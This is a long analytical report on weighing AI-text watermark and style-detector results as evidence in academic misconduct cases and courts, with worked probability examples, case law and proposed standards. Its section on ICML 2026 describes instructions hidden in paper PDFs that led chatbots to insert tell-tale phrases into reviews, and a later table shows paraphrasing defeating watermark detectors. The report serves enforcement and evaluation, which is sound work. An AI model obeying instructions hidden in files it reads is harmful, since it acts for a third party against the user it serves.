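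The style detector's ratio of 90 needs checking as well. Epoch AI tested several style detectors on 495 human passages and found low false positive rates. By the rule of three, even a detector that flagged none of them could still wrongly flag 0.6% of human passages. The test also included no passages that mixed human and AI writing, as many school essays do.

### Detectors that combine both signals

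A developer can avoid multiplying ratios by fitting one detector to both scores. Bahri and Wieting (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*. In their main experiment, the open model Gemma-7B-instruct answered 5,233 prompts under several watermarks. The detectors had to distinguish 100 tokens of each answer from a human answer to the same prompt.

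The researchers tried two kinds of combination. In a cascade, the watermark detector decides the clear cases and passes the others to a style detector. In logistic regression, the software gives each score a weight and adds them up. The researchers set the thresholds and weights on a different collection of texts from the one they tested on. Logistic regression did best. With the Gumbel-max watermark, whose own detector was right 90.4% of the time, the results were:

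| Second detector | Accuracy alone | Accuracy combined with the watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, trained to recognise this model's writing | 86.0% | 98.3% |
| Binoculars, a ready-made style detector | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| RADAR, another ready-made style detector | 72.9% | 91.5% |

RoBERTa did worse than Binoculars when each was used alone, but better when each was combined with the watermark detector, partly because it did well where the watermark did badly. On the fifth of prompts that gave Gemma the least choice of words, adding RoBERTa raised accuracy from 75% to over 95%. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the two approaches have different weaknesses. Style detectors did better on short texts, and watermark detectors did better when someone had changed individual words.

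The experiment also showed that the two scores can depend on each other. When Bahri and Wieting made the green-list watermark stronger, the watermark's detector improved from 58% to 90.2%, but RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 82.2%. The stronger watermark had distorted the wording that RoBERTa had learned to recognise. Logistic regression can allow for this because it fits both weights together.

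An accuracy of 98.3% doesn't by itself settle whether one pupil used the marked model. Half of the test texts came from that model. If both error rates were 1.7%, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 58. At a base rate of 2%, the probability that a flagged text came from the model would then be 54%. After another model paraphrased the texts, the watermark detector did little better than chance, and most combinations were little better than the style detector alone. The tests also didn't distinguish legitimate use of the model from misuse, so a combined detector would be no better than the watermark alone at resolving a case like Piotr's translation.

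### Contextual bias and the order of evidence

People who know that an essay tested positive may interpret everything else about it differently. Forensic scientists call this contextual bias. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues showed five fingerprint experts prints that each expert had previously judged to match, and told them the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their conclusions.

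Bassett and colleagues describe the same problem in education. After a positive result, staff search the essay for phrases such as "therefore" and "in conclusion", which people also use often, and overlook personal details that suggest the student wrote it.

A teacher's suspicion is weaker evidence when the teacher already knows the detector result. Suppose a teacher who doesn't know the result finds the drafts suspicious for 60% of cheating pupils and 10% of honest ones, a ratio of 6. If the same teacher, knowing that the result was positive, would find them suspicious for 90% and 45%, the ratio is 2. A panel that still used 6 would count part of the detector result twice.

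The forensic remedy is to fix the order in which an examiner sees the evidence. In linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, a fingerprint examiner records the features of the print from the crime scene before looking at the suspect's. The examiner can revise that record later but has to document the change. A school could adapt the method:

1. The panel writes down the allegation, the base rate and the probability it requires for each possible response.
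2. A colleague who doesn't know which essay tested positive reads its version history and drafts along with those of four other pupils, and records an opinion on each.
3. Another colleague who doesn't know the result asks the same five pupils about their essays.
4. The panel looks at the detector result and combines it with those records.
5. Anyone who then changes their opinion writes down why.

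The third step could be unfair if a seemingly routine conversation is really part of an investigation. Bassett and colleagues accept oral questions as part of an assessment, but argue that a pupil under investigation has a right to silence. The school can avoid this conflict by making a short conversation part of everyone's assignment, before anyone runs the detector.

Schools have particular reason to take such precautions. In a trial, lawyers and experts can dispute what a watermark means before an impartial judge, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that plagiarism cases have much less of this structure. Often one teacher suspects the student, runs the test, conducts the interview and recommends the penalty. That teacher can at least write down an opinion of the drafts before opening the detector report.

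### How sure the school needs to be

Let p be the posterior probability that the allegation is true, C1 the cost of a wrongful finding and C2 the cost of a missed one. If the school acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)C1, because the allegation is false with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is pC2. Acting is better when

(1 − p)C1 < pC2

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

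If a wrongful finding is 19 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. Only the ratio matters, so the school doesn't have to put a value on a pupil's reputation. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, or "more likely than not".

Different responses have different downsides. In this invented example, each row compares a response with the next milder one, starting from doing nothing. The last column shows the total likelihood ratio the evidence must reach at a base rate of 5%.

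| Response | C1 : C2 | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A conversation about how the pupil used AI | 1 : 4 | 20% | 5 |
| A supervised resubmission | 4 : 1 | 80% | 76 |
| Expulsion | 199 : 1 | 99.5% | 3,800 |

A watermark result with a likelihood ratio of 100 would give a posterior probability of 84%. That is high enough to justify a conversation or a resubmission, but far too low for expulsion. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that the question "Was this paper generated by AI?" tends to suggest only one response to a yes, charging the student. Setting a separate threshold for each response gives the school milder options.

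The formula doesn't make a harsh penalty proportionate. If expulsion would be excessive even for a pupil who certainly cheated, sparing that pupil does no harm, so C2 is zero and the threshold is 100%. The school also chooses the values of C1 and C2, while an innocent pupil bears most of the harm that C1 measures. It should therefore agree on the ratio of C1 to C2 for each penalty before it has a particular pupil in mind.

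A detector result can put the probability of AI misuse above 50% even when the exact base rate is unknown. In an example from Bassett and colleagues, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate gives a posterior above 50% at any base rate over about 1.1%, and a school can often be confident that the rate is higher than that. Bassett and colleagues nonetheless deny that any combination of detector results, style markers, changes in writing style, missing drafts, silence or pressured confessions can reach even 50%, mainly because nobody knows the base rate. Their scepticism is better founded for the weaker items. Five independent ones with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would have a combined ratio of only 2.5, which raises a 5% base rate to 12%.

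### A case from start to finish

Leo hands in an 800-token essay. His course lets pupils use AI to translate or improve their wording without declaring it, but not to supply content. The allegation is that Leo had Claude compose the essay. The alternative is that he composed it himself, with or without permitted AI help. All the figures are invented.

The panel estimates that Claude wrote 5% of the essays for this assignment, and thinks the true share is between 2% and 10%. So the prior odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19.

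The essay's green-list score is 5.66, which is far too high to be chance. But the panel estimates that 1% of honest essays carry an equally strong mark, mainly because Claude translated or heavily polished them. Grammar correction alone would rarely produce such a high score. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 100, and the posterior probability is 84%. If the panel stopped here, it could require a supervised resubmission.

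The version history counts against Leo because it shows that nearly the whole essay was pasted in at once. The panel expects this from 80% of pupils who have Claude compose an essay. Since the panel has already counted the watermark, it must compare that figure with the rate among honest pupils whose essays also carry a strong mark. Most of them have had Claude rework their text, and perhaps half paste in the result, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. Using the 10% rate for honest pupils overall would give a ratio of 8 and overstate the evidence.

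The interview counts in his favour. Before anyone ran the detector, Leo explained his argument well and answered an objection to it. The panel expects this from 30% of pupils who had Claude compose the essay and 90% of the honest ones, so the ratio is 1/3. It sees no reason why pasting should affect how well a pupil explains an argument, so it multiplies:

100 × 1.6 × 1/3 ≈ 53

The posterior odds are 53 / 19, or 2.8, and the posterior probability is 74%. The panel decides to talk to Leo about how he used Claude but not to require a resubmission. If it had used 8 for the version history, it would have calculated 93% and required a resubmission.

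The weakest assumption is that 1% of honest essays carry such a strong mark. The table varies that figure along with the base rate.

| Honest essays with a strong mark | Base rate 2% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 78% | 90% | 95% |
| 1% | 52% | 74% | 86% |
| 3% | 27% | 48% | 66% |

All nine results are high enough to justify a conversation, but only three are high enough for a resubmission and none is high enough for expulsion. The panel could narrow the range by asking pupils in an anonymous survey whether they had Claude translate or polish their essays.

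The panel could learn far more from the conversation with Leo. Suppose he shows from his Claude account that he pasted in his own full draft and asked for better wording. If an honest pupil is 100 times as likely to be able to show this as one who had Claude compose the essay, the probability that Claude composed it falls from 74% to about 3%, and the panel should drop the allegation. If the account instead shows that he pasted in the essay question and copied out the answer, the panel has direct evidence of the breach and hardly needs the watermark.

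## Standards for schools, universities and scholarly publishers

Some universities would not let a panel use a detector result at all in a case like Leo's. According to the University of Cambridge's *Generative AI and Assessment*, AI detection software has no proven record of accuracy and provides no evidence for an investigation. The University of Glasgow's *Academic Judgement, Not Detection Software* also tells staff not to upload student work to detectors, because this may breach data protection rules. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* is less strict, treating detector scores and academics' instincts as inadequate only when staff have no other evidence.

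Glasgow prefers academic judgement, based on knowing what a student can do. But judgement also has an error rate, which universities seldom measure. CEPA cites research at the University of Reading in which 94% of exam answers written entirely by AI went undetected. That figure measures missed cases rather than false accusations, but it gives little reason to trust a marker's hunch over a test with a known false positive rate.

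### What regulators and adjudicators have decided

Australia's university regulator, TEQSA, commissioned advice from assessment researchers. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) conclude that detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible" and that universities should focus on redesigning assessment. A university can allow AI within limits, set tasks where AI makes no difference to what the student has to demonstrate, or supervise the work. For example, each subject could include one supervised task that students must pass. The advice is not binding and doesn't prohibit detectors.

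In England and Wales, students can take unresolved complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the OIA criticised universities that had relied too heavily on detection software. The OIA's *Casework note* still allows a panel to weigh a detector report against other evidence, provided the panel understands the report's limitations. The university must prove the misconduct and give the student the detector report and enough time to respond. If it questions the student about the work, it should allow for how long ago the student wrote it.

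In case CS072504 from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), Turnitin's style detector had flagged an international student's assignment. The panel said the student had admitted in an oral examination to using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed only that the student had used Google to find synonyms. Under its own procedures, the university was supposed to ask for drafts, but it hadn't looked at any. It also hadn't considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA accepted a separate finding of collusion but told the university to reconsider the case.

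The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a case (CS072501) in which a university gave an autistic student zero for an essay that software had flagged. The panel had compared the essay with the student's other work without sharing all of that evidence, and had not properly considered the student's notes and plans. The same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted the student wrote without AI. After the OIA upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct.

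The OIA and TEQSA documents predate Anthropic's and OpenAI's watermarks, and the response to those watermarks seems to have been mostly commentary. *A watermark is not proof* (akesha) argues that a Claude watermark may support a conversation with a student but should not by itself trigger an allegation or a penalty. *Mark my words* (Hijazi, 2026) objects that watermarks can't show who did the thinking.

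As of early December 2026, no school or university appears to have published a misconduct finding based on a provider's text watermark. This may be because few institutions have a watermark detector and most keep their misconduct cases confidential. The closest precedents involve other kinds of detection.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

Randy Sue Marber, a trial judge on the Supreme Court in Nassau County, New York, overturned a misconduct finding that had begun with a style detector (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026).

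Orion Newby, who is autistic, entered Adelphi University in August 2024 through a programme that supports students with such conditions. In November he submitted a history essay, with help from one of the programme's tutors. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. According to Oelze's report, Newby denied that AI had written the essay but said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant. According to Newby's petition, he denied using Grammarly to write it. Newby also submitted results from two other style detectors his parents had used, which gave a 0% chance that AI wrote the essay.

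On 3 December Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer, notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop or the university would block his registration. In this notice, the office treated the professor's report as the decision, but Oelze emailed Newby the next day that he had expected Lacombe's team to make its own. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who refused two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

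Newsday reports that in court Adelphi called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and said that Oelze had also relied on the essay's content and his experience grading thousands of papers.

New York courts don't retry a private university's disciplinary cases. They ask whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. Marber found against Adelphi on four points:

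- Oelze's email undermined the allegation on which the later decisions rested.
- Newby did not get the adviser of his choice whom the code of conduct promised.
- Lacombe did not consider the results from the other two detectors.
- Lacombe heard the appeal against his own decision, which made the right of appeal meaningless.

The court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. It did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy or decide whether Newby had used AI. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* wrongly reports that the court found he had not used AI. The result is unusual because American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn such decisions, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026).

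None of the four points depends on how Turnitin works, so a university that handled a watermark result in the same way could lose for the same reasons. But the student would find a watermark result harder to challenge. Newby's parents could run two other style detectors themselves, but they could not have repeated a watermark test without access to the provider's detector. A 0% score from a style detector would also be weak evidence against a strong watermark result, because the two kinds of software detect different features.

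The case also shows why a mild penalty can need strong evidence. A workshop is a small burden, but CBS News reports that a second alleged offence could have led to expulsion. If a university records a first offence on weak evidence, it should not later count that offence towards a much heavier penalty.

### Which style-detector errors a watermark avoids

In the 2023 study of essays by non-native English speakers, the seven style detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of the 91 essays. Some newer results are much better. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test in which Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin, which flagged none of those written entirely by people. This is reassuring but not strong evidence of a low error rate, because even if people had written all 81, the true false positive rate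 could be almost 4%.

Turnitin did worse on mixed essays. Its estimate of the AI-written share was often too high when AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, and consistently too low when AI had written 70% or more. Turnitin replied that real submissions may differ from these artificial mixtures. It also said that it tests to keep false positives below 1% and doesn't report shares below 20%.

A watermark should not cause non-native speakers to be flagged for their style, and it mostly avoids repeated false accusations against the same student. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, point out that even if a stylistic habit is rare overall, someone who has it will test positive every time on a test that looks for it. A watermark key that happens to favour a student's usual phrases could have the same effect, but providers can test for that.

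Changes in how people write also affect watermark detection less than they affect style detectors. Bassett and colleagues note that Turnitin tested its detector on 700,000 papers from before 2019, and argue that students who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it. A style detector could be more likely to flag a student who picks up phrases that a model often uses, but the student's watermark score should not rise much.

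Texts that mix human and AI writing remain a problem for watermarks. A non-native speaker who writes alone is much safer with a watermark detector, but one who uses permitted AI help with language may not be.

### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a different kind of mark in 2026 to catch reviewers who gave submitted papers to a chatbot. ICML had set two policies beforehand. Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their review, but not to judge the paper. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and the reviewer console showed each of them which one to follow.

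*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced Policy A. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that told a language model to include both in its review. A human reader would not see the instruction, but a chatbot given the file could. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time.

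Choosing the phrases at random keeps false positives rare, whatever the reviewers' writing style. The dictionary allows about 14.4 billion pairs of phrases. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30,000 honest reviews each happen to contain ten of the phrases, and that a match requires both phrases chosen for that paper. Ten phrases form 45 pairs, so each review has about a one in 320 million chance of matching, and the chance of even one false match across all 30,000 is about 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the same probability for wrongly flagging any Policy A review. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had found the instruction and was only mentioning it.

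A smaller set of marks would not have been enough. Rao and colleagues, whose method ICML adapted, also tested a set of 1,200 possible opening phrases. With that set, about eight of 10,000 honest reviews could match by chance. A Bonferroni correction that holds the overall error rate to 1% would require a chance of one in a million per review, but with 1,200 phrases the chance is about one in 1,200. Random fake citations gave about 110,000 possibilities and appeared in 98.6% of the AI-written reviews on average.

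The ICML organisers flagged and deleted 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers, and the conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed the 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. The method was easy to evade and was public for almost the whole review period, so it probably caught only the most careless reviewers.

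ICML calls this mark a watermark too, but it differs from a provider's text watermark in several ways:

| | Provider's text watermark | ICML's hidden instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who adds it | The company that runs the model | The conference |
| Which text carries it | Any output of a marked model | Output of a model that read that PDF and followed the instruction |
| What the detector looks for | A statistical pattern across many words | Two known phrases |
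| Who can check a result | Whoever has the key or the provider's detector | Anyone who has the phrases and the review |

ICML's mark therefore supports a more specific allegation than Claude's watermark does. Correcting a review's grammar with Claude can leave traces of Claude's watermark, but the two random phrases chosen for that paper would normally appear only if a model had read the file. The accused reviewer can also check the phrases without asking a company to repeat the test.

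#### Why prior notice mattered

The organisers could act on a match because Policy A left few innocent explanations. They did not have to establish how much a model contributed, since the reviewer had agreed not to use one. The same match under Policy B would have been much weaker evidence of a breach, because those reviewers were allowed to give the paper to a suitable chatbot and have it polish their reviews. The policy also warned that breaking it could lead to the rejection of a reviewer's own submissions.

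The organisers announced the rule but not the hidden instruction. That seems reasonable, because a reviewer can obey a ban without knowing how the organisers will enforce it. The sanction is harder to defend. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference can reject every paper that lists the offending reviewer as an author, which also punishes co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. Agarwal and colleagues do not mention a hearing before the rejections or an appeal afterwards. Some reviewers later admitted the violation, but that doesn't establish that all 506 results were correct.

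NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used hidden instructions later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the reviewer Sören Auer saw the instructions when he converted a PDF to Word. He at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted them. The phrases included "The claims of the paper". Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four of her papers. If NeurIPS used the same ordinary phrases in every paper, it lost the protection ICML gained by choosing phrases at random, and an honest reviewer might use those phrases regularly.

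Auer also argues that such traps presume bad faith and damage trust. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews pasted from AI tools. Bassett and colleagues raise Auer's objection against teachers who hide instructions in assignments. The objection is stronger there because pupils rarely choose their assignments, whereas ICML's reviewers had a say in which policy they followed. A screen reader might also read the hidden text aloud to a blind pupil, who could follow it in good faith.

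### Whether to admit detector results

Bassett and colleagues would bar all use of AI detectors in education. They argue that nobody can verify a detector's result in a real case, because the text's true origin is unknown. They also argue that a person could have written any text a model produces, and they object to classifying text as either human or AI when students often write with a model's help.

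The first argument applies only partly to watermarks, because a school can measure a detector's false positive rate on essays written before AI providers began watermarking text. The second argument would rule out almost all statistical evidence, however small the p-value. The objection about mixed writing is much more serious, because even a correct detection can result from permitted AI help.

Bassett (2026), in *Does 'AI-watermarking' mean the party is over for cheating students?*, repeats several of these doubts about Claude's watermark and adds that AI use is now normal, citing a UK survey in which 94% of undergraduates used AI for assessed work. When use is that common, proof that a student used AI is weak evidence of misconduct unless the rules ban all use.

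Others would treat detector results as one piece of evidence among several. Atamhenwan would treat a Turnitin score above 60% as a key indicator, considered alongside the university's policies and what the student has disclosed. Turnitin's Josh Johnston says a detection should start a conversation. The OIA's approach would also allow a keyed watermark test, though the OIA wrote its guidance with style detectors in mind.

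A ban on watermark evidence is sensible for a school that is told only that a result is "positive" and can't find out the error rate. If the school has a score and a measured false positive rate, a ban would exclude some of the better evidence while still allowing teachers' hunches. It could also hurt an honest pupil, because a negative result can be strong evidence against an allegation of copying a whole essay from a particular model. The better policy is to admit a test that uses the watermark's key, under strict conditions.

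### A proposed standard

These nine requirements are listed in the order a school or university would need them. An institution that can't meet all nine can still talk to the student about the work, but it should not use the detector result to support a finding.

1. **A written rule on permitted use.** The rule should list what students may and may not do for the assignment, such as translating, rewording, correcting grammar or outlining. This prevents the school from punishing help it allowed, such as the grammar corrections in the simulation by Xie and colleagues. ICML's Policy B is a useful model because it gives examples, such as allowing a model to polish a finished review but not to suggest its criticisms. Bassett and colleagues doubt that any rule can say exactly when an assessment begins. A ban on specific acts, such as "no AI-written notes once you have the question", at least reduces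 the uncertainty.

2. **Notice before the work begins.** Students should know the rule, the possible penalties, which detector the school uses and where it will send their work. If they have to keep drafts, the instructions should say so. Otherwise a student may break a rule unknowingly, or look guilty for failing to keep records that nobody asked for.

3. **A minimum length.** A sensible starting point is 400 tokens, or about 300 words, after removing quotations. On the figures that Rijo reports, OpenAI's detector misses far fewer marked passages at that length than at 200 tokens. The limit prevents schools from overrating results on short texts. In the green-list example, with a 0.1% false positive rate, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 44 for 50 tokens but nearly 1,000 for 800. Mathematics, code and heavily edited work need a higher minimum, and some may be unsuitable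 at any realistic length.

4. **A reported score.** The school should obtain the score or p-value, together with a false positive rate measured on comparable student writing. This prevents it from treating a borderline result as a strong one. It also helps to avoid the confusion that a figure like Newby's 100% invites. Turnitin's percentage is an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote, not the probability that the student used AI.

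5. **Disclosure to the student.** Before any hearing, the student should receive the allegation in writing, the detector report, the exact text tested and any earlier essays used for comparison. In case CS072501, the student could not respond to evidence the panel had not shared. For a watermark, the school should also have the provider's detector test the text again if the student disputes which version it tested. This can expose a mistaken upload.

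6. **Corroboration.** At least one other item of evidence should connect the student to the alleged use, such as a conversation in their account or a detailed admission. This prevents a finding against someone who quoted marked text or used a model in a permitted way. A second detector can't meet this requirement, and neither can silence or missing drafts. The panel should record what a student says in an interview word for word, to avoid the mistake in case CS072504. How much evidence it needs depends on the penalty and the cost of a wrongful finding.

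7. **A separate decision-maker.** Someone other than the teacher who made the allegation should decide the case and give written reasons. In Newby's case, the professor and the integrity office each seem to have treated the other as responsible for the decision. A named decision-maker prevents this, and makes it less likely that a teacher's first suspicion becomes the verdict without anyone testing it.

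8. **An appeal to someone new.** The person who hears the appeal should have had no part in the first decision and should be able to consider new evidence. This prevents officials from reviewing their own mistakes, as Lacombe did. The student should also be able to bring an adviser at both stages. If the appeal succeeds, the school should remove the finding from the student's record, so that it can't make a later penalty heavier.

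9. **A record of errors.** The school should record how many texts it tested, how many were positive, and how many of those cases it dropped or overturned. Suppose it investigates 50 positives and clears 15 students. Then at most 70% of its positives led to findings that stood, and a panel that had calculated a 95% probability for typical cases should check its assumptions. The record also prevents the school from forgetting that the same detector wrongly flagged a student before, as happened to the student in case CS072501.

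Journals and conferences can use the same list with some changes. Many peer reviews are shorter than 400 tokens, so a watermark test will often be unsuitable for them. Authors often have a model polish their English, so a watermark in a manuscript is poor evidence of misconduct unless the journal bans that help or requires authors to declare it. An editor should identify who broke the rule before punishing everyone on the paper. If a co-author used a model without telling the others, the journal might have to reject or correct the article, but it need not bar all the authors from submitting again.

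This standard is still hard to meet with current detectors. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark, so it fails the fourth requirement, and Anthropic appears not to have published a false positive rate for student writing. Until that changes, a university should use a result from either company only as a reason to ask the student how they wrote the essay.

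## Standards for courts

When one side in a court case offers a watermark detection as evidence, the judge must first decide whether the jury may hear about it. There appears to be no reported decision yet on an AI provider's text watermark.

Suppose Nadia sues her former employer for discrimination and produces an 800-token typed note of a meeting. She says she wrote it on 10 June 2026 without AI and hasn't changed it since. The employer says she fabricated it for the case and that Anthropic's detector found Claude's watermark in it. Anthropic began marking Claude's output on 2 August, so a genuine watermark would contradict Nadia's account even if she only had Claude polish the wording.

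### Admissibility and weight

Admissibility is whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence, and the judge decides it. Weight is how much the evidence proves, and the jury decides that. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
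- the expert used reliable principles and methods
- the expert applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that a 2023 amendment put the "more likely than not" standard into the text because many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight. If the employer's expert has error rates only for school essays, the judge must decide whether those rates are reliable enough to apply to meeting notes, and can't leave the point to cross-examination. But if a colleague remembers reading the note in June, the jury decides whether to trust the colleague's memory or the detector's result.

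To judge reliability, federal courts use five factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*.

| Daubert factor | How Claude's watermark detector stands |
| --- | --- |
| Testing | Anyone with access can test it on texts of known origin, but few people have access |
| Peer review and publication | Google published SynthID-Text in *Nature*, but Anthropic has not disclosed the settings of its own version |
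| Known or potential error rate | Theory predicts few false positives, but Anthropic appears to have published no measured rate |
| Standards controlling its use | None for courts, and the EU Code sets no maximum error rate |
| General acceptance | Researchers accept the principle, but forensic laboratories have no established practice |

The Supreme Court called this inquiry flexible, so a judge doesn't just count the factors a method meets. For Nadia's note, the error rate matters most, because without it the jury can't tell how strong the result is.

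### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, but the employer might instead call an office manager who pasted the note into the detector and printed the result. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin describes this gap in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

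The proposed Rule 707 was meant to close the gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 would have applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of basic scientific instruments (UIC Law Library, *Proposed New FRE 707*). Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, and some feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth of Berkeley's law school replied to this second concern that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

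In May 2026 the committee that Furman chairs redrafted the rule. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. This version may not cover a green-list detector, which only counts tokens.

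The committee did not put the redraft out for comment. In June its overseer, the Standing Committee, sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had said in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

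Rule 707 is not law, but its draft note is still a useful guide. Under the note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether the opponent has access to it. Based on what is public now, Anthropic's detector would do badly on all four criteria.

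#### A watermark as grounds for calling a document fake

The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which defines AI-generated content to include text. A party who calls an item an AI fabrication would first need to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Nadia's own testimony would usually be enough to get her note admitted now. Under the draft, it ordinarily would not be enough if a judge accepted the watermark result as sufficient evidence of fabrication. A false positive could therefore keep a genuine note from the jury.

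Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has proposed listing facts that could support such a challenge, including odd metadata, a missing original file and known use of AI tools by the person offering the item (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Known use of AI tools is weak evidence because so many people use AI at work.

The committee discussed the draft in Boston on 15 October 2026. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that no single check works for all AI content because companies use separate watermarks. Anderson, who was speaking mainly about images, expected the technology to improve but never to be fully reliable. But Rule 702 doesn't require complete reliability, and courts hear DNA evidence even though laboratories make mistakes. The committee has no urgent reason to act, because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered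 a survey in early 2026 had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

### England and Wales

Criminal courts in England and Wales admit expert opinion on matters outside the jury's ordinary knowledge if the opinion is reliable enough. Under the Criminal Practice Directions, judges should consider factors such as the extent and quality of the expert's data and whether the opinion properly accounts for the margin of uncertainty. These factors are similar to those in Daubert.

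In England, an expert who wants to give a likelihood ratio must address *R v T* (2010). The Court of Appeal quashed a murder conviction in that case because a footwear examiner had relied on a likelihood ratio calculated from poor data on how common the shoes were. It held that courts should not use such ratios outside DNA and possibly other fields with a "firm statistical base". Many statisticians objected that an expert who leaves out the number still has to compare how probable the evidence is under each side's account. Watermark evidence could meet the court's condition more easily than footwear evidence, because a provider can run its detector on as many unwatermarked texts as it likes. Until someone publishes the results of such tests, though, an English judge would have good reason to refuse a numerical ratio.

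Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the Civil Rules Committee in Ontario, Canada, has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November.

### Foundational validity and validity as applied

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several forensic methods that compare features such as fingerprints and bite marks. It asked two questions about each method and matched them to the last two requirements of Rule 702.

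A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates low enough for its intended use. PCAST wanted more than one such study, run by people with no stake in the outcome. It found that firearms comparison fell short because there had been only one suitable study.

A watermark detector always gives the same text the same score, but that doesn't make the score accurate. Measuring accuracy requires tests on texts of known origin. Meta's test of TextSeal on a million Wikipedia passages is good evidence about false positives, but Meta was testing its own product, and the results don't cover Claude's watermark. Claude's detector hasn't yet been publicly shown to have foundational validity, although the theory behind it is stronger than the theory behind bite-mark analysis.

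Validity as applied means that the examiner used the method properly in this case and claims no more than the studies support. The examiner must have tested the right text with the right detector, and the validation studies must have used texts similar to the disputed one. Meeting notes often repeat names, headings and bullet points, which can raise the score of unwatermarked text, so an error rate measured on essays might not apply to Nadia's note.

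### The forensic-readiness study

Tamim and Khan tested three watermarks against the Daubert factors and concluded that none met the standard courts require. They used an open-source toolkit, MarkLLM, to produce 30 watermarked texts per scheme, two for each of 15 prompts. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote the texts for the two green-list schemes, and Gemma-2-9b-it wrote those for SynthID-Text. Qwen then paraphrased all of them many times. The researchers kept only paraphrases that stayed close to the original in meaning but differed enough in wording.

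| | Green list from the preceding token | One fixed green list | SynthID-Text (MarkLLM version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked texts missed before any attack | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Paraphrases of detected texts that tested negative or uncertain | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Paraphrased human texts flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

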